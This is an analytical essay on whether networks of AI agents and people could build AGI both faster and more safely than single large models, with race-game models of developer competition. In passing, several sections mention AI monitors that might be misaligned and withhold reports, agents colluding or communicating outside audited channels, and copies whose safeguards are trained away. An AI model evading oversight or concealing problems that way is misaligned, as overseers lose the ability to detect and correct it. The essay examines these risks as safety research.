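# Speed and safety in building AGI, and the claim that collective methods improve both

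## What speed, safety and collective methods mean here

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. The companies closest to building it mostly train single models with more and more computation and data. Many people who worry about the risks assume that a safer route would be slower. Some researchers disagree, claiming that a network of many AI systems, perhaps including people, could reach AGI sooner than a larger single model and would also be safer. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "sooner" and "safer" mean, and on what kind of network they mean.

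### AGI, agents and alignment

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Shane Legg co-authored, reports that Legg coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. There is still no standard definition. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which collects rival definitions, also cites a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define it instead as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard, divided into ten domains. It scored GPT-4 at 27% and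 GPT-5 at 57%.

A date for AGI can be no more precise than the definition of AGI it relies on. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he too thought "we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

One result in that dispute bears directly on networks. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments whose rules the AI has to work out by acting in them. Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers see this gap as a reason to discount the higher score. But the model was the same both times, which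 raises the question of whether the capability belongs to the model or to the whole system. Burnell and colleagues would judge the whole system, including its tools and any calls it makes to other AIs, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts and nobody uses the bare model. They concede that this awkwardly makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Anyone who accepts their rule should also accept that a network can be an AGI when none of its members is one, which is usually called patchwork AGI.

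Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task. The US government now uses the term differently. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". A recent US government document about "super intelligence" may therefore concern ordinary software.

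An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as search or a code interpreter. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task and exchange messages or results.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that people who use the word often disagree about what they are trying to align. In the plainest usage it describes, an AI is aligned if it does what we want, so any botched task counts as misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines misalignment more narrowly, as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. If the system causes harm without realising it, the paper calls that a mistake. The distinction matters for teams of agents because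 garbling a handover to another agent and hiding a problem from an overseer may produce the same bad result but need different remedies.

### Senses of speed

Speed can mean the year in which the first AGI exists anywhere, and Shah and colleagues thought 2030 was plausible. It can also mean how soon a given developer reaches a given level of capability, which is what "development speed" means below. People who talk about an AI race usually mean how far one developer is ahead of the next.

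A project's pace, its lead over competitors and the date of AGI can easily change independently of one another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a company that cuts its safety testing to deploy sooner. Its competitors respond in kind, so every project speeds up, but their relative positions stay roughly the same and they all invest less in safety than they would like. A project that is behind can also double its pace without changing the date of AGI, if it still fails to catch the leader.

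The value of a lead depends on what happens once someone builds AGI. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) describes a scenario where AI at some level of performance begins to improve very rapidly inside a single laboratory and gives its owner a decisive advantage. A project in that scenario loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build, even if the system is twice as capable and half the price. In another of his scenarios, AI agents take over the economy gradually, across decades, and cost and performance decide the outcome, so the date hardly matters. He offers these scenarios as illustrations and says he does not consider them the most likely futures. Still, belief in the first scenario may be enough to change behaviour. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that worry about a rival's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible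 actors to cut corners.

### Senses of safety

Safety also has several meanings. It can mean that a system does what its developers and users intend, that a project contains its failures whatever the system tries to do, or that the world faces a low chance of catastrophe from any source.

Shah and colleagues treat training and containment as separate lines of defence. Developers train the model to pursue the intended goal, then guard against the training having failed by treating the model like an untrusted insider, restricting its access, running it in a closed environment and monitoring its actions. Good containment can make a project fairly safe even if the model is badly aligned. Carelessness is still a risk when the model is well aligned, because somebody may steal it or use it for harm.

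Shah and colleagues acknowledge that neither defence secures the world, because restraint may accomplish little if an incautious competitor races ahead, and a malicious user who meets strong safeguards at one company can go to another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of AI competition, uses a separate term for the hazard that a developer imposes on everyone else, apart from its other reasons to race. Some harms are no single agent's fault, because they come from how several people, organisations or AI systems interact. Shah and colleagues call these structural risks and leave them outside the scope of their paper. That is a large omission for anyone who proposes to build AGI out of many interacting agents, and checking the agents one at a time would not address these risks.

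An invented example shows how a claim can be true in one sense and false in another. Three companies are each four years from AGI, and each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. One of them discovers a network design that takes three years and halves the chance to 1%. The design is cheap and easy to imitate, so the other two copy it within weeks and seven newcomers enter the field. The inventor can truthfully say that its method is faster and safer. Its pace has improved by a year and its own risk has halved. Its lead, though, is still close to zero, and if the projects fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe has gone from

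$$1 - 0.98^3 \approx 5.9\%$$

to

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

Without the newcomers, it would have dropped to about 3%. So the effect on the world depends on how many others adopt the design, and testing the design itself cannot measure that.

### The safety-speed frontier

Picture a chart with development speed along the bottom and safety up the side, in whichever sense of safety one has fixed beforehand. Every known method of building AGI is a point on it. The upper right-hand edge of the cloud of points is the safety-speed frontier: the most safety obtainable at each speed with the methods now known. In symbols, if $M$ is the set of known methods and method $m$ has speed $v(m)$ and safety $s(m)$, the frontier is

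$$F(v) = \max\{\, s(m) : m \in M,\ v(m) \ge v \,\}.$$

A developer on the frontier can move along it by skipping some tests to ship sooner at greater risk, or by doing the opposite. It can also shift the frontier by finding a design that is both faster and safer than the old ones, which adds a point to $M$ beyond the old edge. People who favour collective methods claim to have found such a shift.

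$F$ can never rise as $v$ rises, because requiring more speed only removes methods from consideration. The trade-off along the frontier therefore follows partly from the definition, and is not evidence that safety work slows down any actual company. A company may well be below the frontier, where it could improve both speed and safety. A single model can also be below the frontier, so a collective that beats it on both measures has not necessarily shifted the frontier. To do that, the collective has to beat the best single-model method available at that speed.

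Much of the writing on AI races considers only trade-offs between speed and safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models teams that advance through a fixed number of development steps and choose between playing safe and playing unsafe. It assumes that safe play costs more and is slower because precautions take time and effort. That is reasonable for a precaution that a team adds to a finished design. But because the model assumes the slowdown, its results cannot be evidence for it.

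Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a different approach in April 2025. They write that developers should "expand the Pareto frontier" for each design choice where safety might reduce performance. "Pareto frontier" is the standard name for an edge of this kind. They expect developers to expand it mostly by making safe designs perform better, so that choosing them sacrifices less performance. They also recommend measuring the trade-off, ideally in conditions close to real use. Their best example of improving both safety and performance is a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Doing so improves its answers and lets an overseer check the reasoning for signs of trouble. This gain may not last, because the written reasoning does not always match what the model computes, and models that reason in a form no human can read might one day perform better.

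They expect agents that deliberately optimise less hard to lose too much performance to be worth using. They are more hopeful about AI that works like a set of services under a person's command, each with a narrow task and limited resources. This adds some overhead, but they argue that it keeps most of the value, because the problems people want solved require expertise and rarely full autonomy. Many multi-agent systems divide their work in much the same way.

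Their advice does not apply directly to development speed, because they use "performance" to mean the cost, speed or reasoning ability of the system itself. An agent that explains each step runs more slowly, but its developers may find its faults earlier and finish the project sooner.

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the alignment tax as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned, relative to an unaligned alternative. This includes developer time, computation and lost performance as well as money. With no tax, there is no reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the other extreme, aligning the system removes all of its performance and makes it useless. The EA Forum's list of sources for the idea includes a 2017 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the development time that aligning an AGI would add, so time was an early concern.

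Around the end of 2022, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do. He proposed measuring it by the extra computation needed to recover the lost performance, so an aligned model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. A development tax is the labour and money that alignment takes. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a trained model into a sufficiently aligned one. This took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, but only about three by the time Leike wrote, because the team could reuse its data and code. He did not expect the saving to continue automatically, since models whose work is too difficult for people to judge will need new methods.

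Only the time-to-deployment tax is a delay by definition. The others slow a project down if they use researchers or computing power that it would otherwise have spent on capability, and a project with plenty of both may be delayed very little. A tax can also be negative, as when alignment training raises a model's benchmark scores. Low taxes matter for adoption too. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's first widely used alignment method, warns that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax. Accepting the tax moves a project along the frontier, while lowering it shifts the frontier.

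### Kinds of collective method

A collective method builds capable AI by combining many agents, people or both, instead of training one larger model. The distinction has blurred, because a product sold under one model's name may already call on other models. The two approaches still differ in how they are supposed to gain capability, either by training one model more or by adding members and coordinating them better. The term "collective method" covers at least three different arrangements.

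In a network of AI agents, one company might run a thousand copies of a model, give them different roles and have them check one another's work. No person needs to be involved between the instruction and the result. The hope is that working in parallel will increase speed and that the checks will improve safety. However, copies of one model may miss the same errors, and Shah and colleagues warn that AI monitors may be misaligned and choose not to report what they see.

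In a network of people and AI, humans do part of the system's work. Kaplan's *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence* (2024), a white paper for his company iQ, describes potentially millions of people and agents solving problems together on a common architecture that anyone can audit, though the individual agents may remain opaque. People teach the agents expertise and values, and every participant has a vote on the ethics and behaviour of the whole. Kaplan claims that this is both the fastest and the safest path to superintelligence, and iQ is seeking patents on the designs he is promoting. People are slower than software, so the claim about speed becomes harder to sustain as more decisions wait for them.

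Decentralised ownership concerns who holds the models, data and computers, and who may decide what happens to them. It is independent of how the system works inside, so a single company or a thousand owners can own either one large model or a million agents. Kaplan's vote gives participants a say in how the system behaves but doesn't determine who owns it. Spreading ownership could keep any one party from gaining too much power, though it might also leave nobody able to switch the system off.

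Evidence about one arrangement does not transfer to another without further argument. For example, a finding that five copies of a model outperform one copy on a programming task is evidence about agents, but not about whether voters would keep a superintelligence honest or whether a thousand owners would act in time.

The case for collectives therefore depends on three separate questions. Do collectives gain capability sooner than the best single model the same money would buy? Are they safer, and does that mean a safer system, a safer project or a safer world? Does safety work slow development in practice, or mainly in theoretical models that assume it does?

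## The argument that a network of agents is faster and safer to build

Craig Kaplan makes the boldest version of the claim that a collective is both the faster and the safer way to build AGI. He studied at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s under Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and later ran a company that pooled ordinary investors' stock forecasts. According to the podcast London Futurists, he now wants to reduce P(Doom), the probability that AI wipes out humanity, while increasing "P(Zoom)". Kaplan (2023) argued in *Surviving AI, Episode 13 Short* that the fastest and safest path to AGI is a network of people and AI agents. The summary of his AGI-24 conference talk in iQ Company's *Selected AI, AGI, and SuperIntelligence Conference Presentations and Panel Discussions* claims only that this "may" be so. His July 2024 white paper makes the claim less cautiously and gives his reasons.

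### The steps of the argument

Kaplan begins with his objections to large language models. A model stores its knowledge in billions or trillions of numbers that nobody can interpret, so nobody can predict exactly how it will respond. Its developers cannot design it to be safe and have to correct it after training. They pay people to coax harmful answers out of the model and then train it not to give them. Kaplan compares this to Whack-a-Mole because the supply of possible harmful answers is endless. A model that refuses to explain how to make a bioweapon may still explain it to someone who claims to be writing a novel about a mad scientist. Some companies have one AI check another against written principles, which Kaplan also dislikes because it makes AI responsible for AI safety.

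His alternative builds safety into the connections between models. A developer customises existing language models into agents, which work together on problems under explicit rules, like the handwritten rules of expert systems from AI's early decades. Superintelligence is supposed to arise in the network as a whole. Nobody has to invest billions and wait 2 to 10 years for more powerful models, and a company or country that adopts the design could have superintelligence two to three years earlier than projected.

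Kaplan defends auditing only the exchanges between agents, and not their inner workings, by arguing that we don't know what goes on in one another's brains either, yet society manages by regulating what people do. The designers build the safety features in from the start and test only to confirm that they work. The participants' teaching and votes are supposed to align the network with human values. When somebody trains a larger model, it can join the network, so the network will "always" be more intelligent than any of its parts.

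The argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. A network of existing models can do things that its best member cannot do alone.
2. Designing such a network and getting it to work takes less time than training the next larger model.
3. What the agents say and do in the open determines what the network does, so an audit of it will catch the dangers.
4. Safety designed in at the start costs less than safety tested in at the end.
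5. People's values and votes still steer the network when its agents think much faster than people do.
6. Whoever builds the network first keeps it open and democratic, even with a dominant position within reach.

Kaplan could easily be right about speed and wrong about safety, or the reverse.

### What iQ has published and what it sells

Kaplan wrote in 2024 that his approach could deliver "transparent and safe SuperIntelligence today". He also wrote that his company, iQ, had finished turning his outline into a working system. As support, he offers a set of abstracts covering more than 1,800 pages of patent-pending inventions and design disclosures. The white paper contains no test of the design, and none of the titles in iQ Company's *Research* mentions a working version or a test. The list includes a paper from the AGI-25 conference, *Designing Safe SuperIntelligence*, and a 2025 white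 paper on whether language models can pick stocks. More than two years have passed since the 2024 white paper, about as long as the head start he promised.

A small company may not have the money to run millions of agents, so the lack of a full system proves little. But if the parts already exist and are cheap to connect, the company should be able to afford a modest prototype. A prototype that beat its best single agent on even a few hard tasks would be better evidence than the patent applications.

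Kaplan has a commercial interest in the answer. iQ Company's *Consulting* says the company gives away its basic designs and offers paid advice to selected organisations. It claims that building safety into the architecture is cheaper, more reliable and faster to market than adding it later, but gives no figures. Elsewhere iQ Company describes its designs for AGI and superintelligence as the world's safest and most powerful.

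In *Safe and Responsible SuperIntelligence with Dr. Craig Kaplan*, an interview on the podcast *Conversations with Zena, my AI Colleague*, Kaplan says a pause is unrealistic because competitors would carry on, and that regulation might slow development a little at most. In his experience, investors ignore any proposal that won't make them more money. He therefore requires an approach to be more profitable as well as faster and safer. Setting these conditions may be politically sensible, but it doesn't show that his own design meets them.

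### Who claims speed and who claims safety

Most other people who favour collectives claim less. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, comes closest to claiming that they improve both speed and safety. Drexler describes general AI as a growing collection of services that each perform a task, including the task of developing new services. He calls the automation of AI research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, in which AI helps to improve AI at an accelerating rate, and says this doesn't require an AGI agent that rewrites itself.

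Drexler also says that transparency and control need not slow development, because people can guide and monitor the work from outside the central research loop, and because basic research raises fewer safety concerns than systems that act in the world. Kaplan goes further and says that the safe design is the faster one. Drexler gives more warnings than Kaplan, though. He thinks the services model reduces the problem of controlling AGI but doesn't solve it, and that the services could still help somebody build a dangerous AGI agent.

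Ben Goertzel, who has organised workshops and conferences on AGI since the 2000s, argues mainly about safety. In his 2026 essay *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he promotes his own system, Hyperon, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning and with programs that evolve by trial and error. Hyperon is meant to run on ordinary computers around the world, coordinated by a blockchain called ASI Chain, with no central owner. He expects it to outperform the large companies' models in some practical ways before long, but he gives no estimate of time saved and regards the choice between fast and slow as the wrong question. Shapira's debate with him is titled *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, but wanting AGI sooner doesn't show that a network would get there sooner.

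Louis Rosenberg's networks consist of people, with AI agents carrying ideas between them. In VentureBeat, he argues that this is a safer path to superintelligence because human values are present at every level. He says the path looks much more feasible than it used to, but doesn't say it would reach superintelligence first. He too has a stake, since he founded the company Unanimous AI in 2014 to develop such systems.

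In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), all members of a Google research team, expect more powerful AI to come from richer societies of people and agents rather than from one "colossal oracle", but they offer no date and do not compare development times. They discuss safety at length, focusing mostly on institutions that have yet to be built. Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, is more ambivalent, suggesting that a collective AGI might be easier to interpret and more flexible than a single one, but that its developers could have trouble fine-tuning it and managing its agency.

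The claim that networks are both faster and safer rests largely on Kaplan. The others agree with parts of it, and their arguments help show which parts are weak.

### Whether a network would arrive sooner

A group can beat its average member and still lose to its best one. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and the majority wins. If each agent is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time, which is a real gain. Now replace one of the three with an agent that is right 90% of the time. The majority is right with probability

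$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.4^2) + 0.1 \times 0.6^2 \approx 0.79,$$

so the strong agent would do better alone. Giving it more votes only helps up to a point. The best possible weighting ignores the two weaker agents altogether, and the group is then exactly as good as its best member.

Rosenberg's favourite experiment has this problem. As he describes it in VentureBeat, 240 people looked at a photograph of a jar containing 659 gumballs and guessed the number in an online survey. The average person was off by 55%. ChatGPT, given the same photograph, was off by 42%, and the mean of all the survey answers was off by 25%. The same people also discussed the question by text in 47 small groups, while AI agents passed arguments between neighbouring groups. After four minutes they settled on an answer that was off by 12%.

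The improvement over the survey mean is impressive, but it comes from a single jar, and some of it may have come from giving people a second look. The comparison is also with the average member. A few of the 240 guesses were probably off by less than 12%, but nobody could have known beforehand whose. AI developers usually do know which of their models is strongest, because they have tested them, so a network of models has to beat its best member.

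Kaplan would presumably answer that his agents do more than vote. They can divide a problem into pieces, and an agent may spot an error in an answer it could not have produced itself. I think this is the best reason to expect gains from networks. But the size of the gain depends on how well a task divides and how easy its results are to check, so "always" is too strong.

Connecting agents with different skills can add breadth without adding depth. A good programmer and a good chemist can do things together that neither could do alone, even if neither improves. That helps with AGI, which has to be broad. But Kaplan promises superintelligence, which also needs depth, and in the same white paper he calls the language models of 2024 typically mediocre and well short of top human experts in many fields. He needs to explain how mediocre parts add up to an excellent whole in every field, and the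 society-wide analogies don't do that.

Evans and colleagues offer some evidence that reasoning benefits from a group, but it comes from single models. In earlier work they found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate a kind of conversation in which several perspectives question and check one another. They strengthened this pattern and concluded that it accounts for the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Training that rewards a model only for correct answers also makes it more conversational. They take this to mean that robust reasoning is social even when it happens in one mind. They may be right, but the finding complicates the case for networks as the alternative to larger models, because training a single model can apparently already supply some of the benefit of a group.

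They also argue that networks of AI agents are the next step in a long historical sequence. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let each generation build on the last, and writing and law allowed institutions to do what no member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the economy, but the system he worked in functioned as if it understood them.

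The network scientist Petter Holme, who admires Evans's work, finds the inference unconvincing. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he replies that groups also produce collective stupidity, and cites the diminishing returns of academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale well. He suggests that humanity may have progressed this far because its intelligence exceeded its stupidity, and that the two now roughly cancel out. Agents that learned from us could then reach the same limit. Holme doesn't claim to know that this is so, but he argues that the historical analogy fits his story as well as theirs, and that AI may soon resemble human society too little for analogies to help. He also warns that people with a vested interest are poor guides to when the breakthrough will come.

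Even if a network can beat its best member, Kaplan still has to show that it would do so earlier. He gives no calculation for the saving of two to three years. The figure also fits poorly with the rest of the white paper, which reports estimates that superintelligence is 2 to 10 years away and claims that a network could deliver it immediately, which would save the full 2 to 10 years.

Using existing models saves the time it takes to train new ones, but finding rules that make them work well together can be slow. In Conversations with Zena, my AI Colleague, Kaplan says his system for combining amateur stock forecasts took 14 years to beat the best professionals. That system had a single task with a clear score. AI researchers can run experiments much faster than he could with human investors, but they would have to coordinate work on nearly every task.

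His network gets stronger by absorbing large models rather than replacing them, so somebody still has to spend the billions he wants to save. Competitors could buy access to many of the same models and copy the arrangement. The inventor would keep its lead only if its patents held up or the network improved itself faster than others could follow.

### Whether auditing the exchanges is enough

Kaplan's comparison with society is worth taking seriously, because we live among millions of minds we cannot inspect. But watching people's behaviour works partly because people are alike in ways that AI agents need not be. People cannot make a thousand copies of themselves overnight, most have roughly similar abilities, and nearly all care about the threat of prison. We also punish many harmful acts only after they happen, which is a poor model for a system whose worst failure could kill everyone.

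Auditing the agents' exchanges protects people only if the agents cannot act or communicate outside the recorded channels, their messages mean what they appear to mean, and someone notices a problem and stops the system in time. These conditions are demanding. If the record showed one agent asking another for a routine software change, for example, the auditor would still need to know why the first agent requested it.

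The volume of messages is another obstacle. A million agents that each sent one message a minute would produce 1.44 billion messages a day. If a human auditor took ten seconds per message and worked an eight-hour shift, reading everything would take 500,000 auditors. In practice AI would have to do most of the reading, and Kaplan proposes in the interview that agents watch one another once people can no longer follow. This is close to the arrangement he criticises in his white paper, where he objects to making AI responsible for AI safety. He can reply that many agents with different values are better guards than one model with one company's principles. That reply is reasonable, but it makes his network's safety depend on how independent and honest the guards are.

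Drexler relies less on monitoring. He agrees that deep-learning systems may remain opaque but argues that developers can still control them by restricting the information and resources each one receives. For example, a translation service with no access to email can't send a harmful email, whatever happens inside it. This seems to me more reliable than auditing alone, at least for narrow services, but it becomes harder to apply as agents need wider access to do their jobs. He also thinks that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt, a premise on which any scheme of mutual checks depends.

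Goertzel also wants the parts themselves to be open to inspection. In Hyperon, he says, people can read chains of logical inference, query the system's store of knowledge and inspect the programs that evolve inside it. If this works, an auditor would learn more than the agents' messages reveal. But Goertzel cannot simply use the strongest existing language models, so his design gives up the main source of Kaplan's promised speed. Kaplan's design can use those models because it accepts their opacity. It isn't clear that any design can be both as fast to build as Kaplan promises and as open to inspection as Goertzel wants.

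Evans and colleagues look to institutions for the answer. A court works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them, and Evans and colleagues think large populations of agents will need similar roles. They imagine a labour department's AI that audits a company's hiring algorithm for unequal effects, and AI systems in different branches of government that check one another. People would remain part of these institutions. The proposal gives some structure to Kaplan's loose talk of checks and balances. But well-designed roles have not always protected human courts from capture, and the essay doesn't show that agents would keep to their roles.

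Kaplan's claim that safety is cheaper to design in than to test in comes from software engineering. He wrote a book about quality methods at IBM. Designers of ordinary software can usually state what would count as a defect. Kaplan himself says nobody can do this for a language model, because nobody can predict its responses. A network of these models would have the same problem, and its designers would also have to test for bad interactions. Preventing faults might still be cheaper than repairing them, but we can't assume the saving would be as large as in conventional software.

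### Votes, owners and copies

Kaplan gives the vote to the people who take part and to "their associated AI agents", so the rules would have to stop a rich participant from running ten thousand agents and outvoting a small country. A deeper difficulty is how long people can keep up with the agents. In the interview, Kaplan expects people to manage this "for the next few years", during which they should act as role models. But the white paper says the system will stay safe even when people can no longer keep pace.

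In his account, personalised agents link the two periods. He expects companies to offer agents that learn from their owners' data, and hopes these agents will pick up their owners' values as well as their expertise. Millions of them could then represent humanity at machine speed. But an agent trained on someone's social media posts may have learned how that person behaves online and very little about how she would weigh the benefits of a new medical technology against its risks. Getting an AI to apply a person's values faithfully in situations the person never considered is part of the alignment problem, and this approach would have to solve it for every participant.

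Kaplan concedes that his designs do not guarantee that the network's values will stay the same as it evolves. They are supposed to ensure that it starts out aligned, and to provide ways of updating its values and policing bad agents later. The lack of a guarantee is a large limitation, because he set out to address fears about what happens after AI becomes autonomous and far smarter than people.

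His account of the profits also creates a problem for his claim that the system will be open and democratic. He says that a company or country that gets superintelligence first will have a tremendous advantage, and that if the system keeps improving itself, it may come to dominate its competitors and the market. An owner in that position could abolish the participants' vote, and no outside competitor would be strong enough to stop it. Perhaps a dominant network with millions of participants would still be better than a dominant black box. But the participants would need some power that the owner couldn't take away, such as control of the computers. The white paper offers investors dominance but doesn't explain how participants would get that power.

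Goertzel gives ownership much more attention. He argues that openness is neither safe nor dangerous in itself, and that the answer depends on seven conditions:

- whether AGI needs giant computers that governments could monitor
- whether people can observe what it is doing
- how suddenly it improves once it starts improving itself
- whether somebody can split off a copy and use it alone
- whether the shared network keeps outpacing such copies
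- whether early advantages favour attack or defence
- whether those in charge are well-meaning and competent

Goertzel's central concern is copying, because anyone who downloads an ordinary open model can train away its safeguards. He hopes to prevent this by putting the value in the running network, with its shared model of the world and its market of cooperating agents, so that a stolen copy would lose most of its power and fall further behind each day. Kaplan needs something similar if he wants to publish his designs and still keep a lead.

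Goertzel names three weaknesses in his own case. First, a copy might be much less intelligent than the network and still be dangerous. For example, a group could use an AGI a tenth as capable to make a pandemic weapon. An attacker needs a brief advantage in one field, while the defenders have to be ready in all of them. Second, a determined state could rebuild much of the network's advantage. Third, nobody has worked out how to keep rich participants from capturing the network's government, a particular danger where voting power depends on how much of a digital currency somebody holds.

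He also argues that a pause on AI development cannot work because AGI won't need the giant data centres that inspectors could watch. That is still a forecast, and he is trying to make it come true with his own project, Hyperon. If Hyperon succeeds on ordinary computers, governments will lose one of the few practical ways to check whether developers are keeping to a pause, whether or not the network turns out to be safe.

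## Mathematical models of developers racing to AGI

Economists and AI researchers have modelled the competition to build AGI as a game in which developers choose how careful to be, and the rules determine who wins and how much harm a disaster does. Solving such a game usually means finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. If a network of agents made AGI safer with little or no loss of speed, as Kaplan claims, the outcomes of these games should change, and solving the equations would show by how much.

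### Racing to the Precipice

Much of the later work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That project succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

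Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is the "enmity" between the teams. Teams therefore don't care who wins when $e = 0$, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when $e = 1$. Anyone who shares Kaplan's belief that the first superintelligence will give its owner a tremendous advantage should probably choose a high $e$.

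Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let $D$ be the leader's capability minus the follower's. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below $s - D$. So overtaking is worth at most $s - D$ to the follower, while staying behind is worth $(1-e)s$. It stays behind as long as

$$s - D \le (1-e)s, \quad\text{which means}\quad s \le \frac{D}{e}.$$

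The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses $D/e$, or 1 if $D/e$ is larger than 1. This matches the paper's formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower sets its safety at 0.2. It gets $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ by losing and could get no more than 0.2 by overtaking, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader became any more careful, the follower would win with a safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

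The paper doesn't discuss the range of equilibria in this example. The leader's safety can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, because the follower could force it down by keeping its own safety below 0.2. But a follower that won with safety that low would be worse off than if it had lost. Ruling out such self-defeating choices leaves only 0.4, so the 60% is the model's most optimistic result for these numbers.

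Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over random capabilities, drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. With $\mu = 1$ and an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give an average disaster risk of 42% for two fully informed teams and 67% for five. If two teams each know only their own capability, the risk is 56%. If neither knows even its own capability, the risk is zero, because neither can tell whether cutting corners would change who wins. Armstrong and colleagues therefore warn that information can make a race more dangerous.

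### What cheaper safety would change

*Racing to the Precipice* has no term for the cost of safety, so the following extension is new here. Suppose safety costs only a fraction $k$ of the speed it costs in the original, which makes a team's score $c - ks$. The follower now has to cut its safety below $s - D/k$ to overtake, and the same steps give

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{D}{ke}\right).$$

In the example, halving $k$, the speed lost per unit of safety, doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. At $k = 0.4$, the leader is fully safe. If safety doesn't reduce speed at all, developers gain nothing by cutting it, and the dilemma disappears.

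That is good news for anyone with a cheap way to be safe, but it assumes that both teams have it. If the leader's fraction is $k_1$ and the follower's is $k_2$, the leader's safety is $D/(k_1 - k_2(1-e))$, or 1 if that is above 1 or the denominator is zero or negative. With the same lead and enmity, halving the cost of safety has these effects:

| Who has the cheaper safety | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
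|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.40 | 60% |
| Both teams | 0.80 | 20% |
| Only the leader | 1.00 | 0% |
| Only the follower | 0.27 | 73% |

The last row is surprising. A follower that loses little speed by being safe can overtake the leader without taking as large a risk, so the leader cuts its own safety to stay ahead. A small company that invents a safer design is likely to be a follower, and in this model its invention makes the world more dangerous until the leader adopts it too.

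The size of the lead matters as much as the speed lost to safety. If a design halves $k$ but is so easy to copy that it also halves $D$, the chance of disaster stays at 60%. Two exactly matched teams take no precautions if safety slows them down at all. This is partly an artefact of a model in which the tiniest advantage wins everything, but it means that a very small loss of speed can have very different results from no loss.

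Averaged over random capabilities, halving $k$ is the same as doubling $\mu$. For two informed teams with $\mu = 1$ and an enmity of 0.5, either change lowers the average risk from 42% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest raising $\mu$ by steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

The model does not include how long it takes to build AGI. A method that raised both teams' capabilities by the same amount would not change the lead or the risk, even if AGI arrived years earlier. The extension can therefore be used to test whether making safety easier to achieve would make a race less dangerous, but not whether a network would build AGI sooner.

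Reducing the enmity between developers can also raise the leader's safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) proposes doing this by having developers promise part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the winner must give away half, and everyone regards the money going to those causes as 20% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, the effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. That is almost as large a rise as halving how much safety slows developers would produce. This approach requires no technical discovery, but the winner must keep its promise.

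### Races in which unsafe developers move faster

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers racing over many rounds. A safe developer pays a small cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and, as in the 2020 model of heterogeneous races, gains speed by skipping precautions. It moves at speed $v > 1$, so it finishes a race of $W$ steps in $W/v$ rounds, but it loses everything with probability $p$.

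When the finish is near, the final prize $B$ matters far more than anything earned along the way. Two safe developers share the prize, which gives each $B/2W$ per round. Two unsafe developers share it sooner but may lose it, which gives each $(1-p)vB/2W$. Both are better off safe when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{v}.$$

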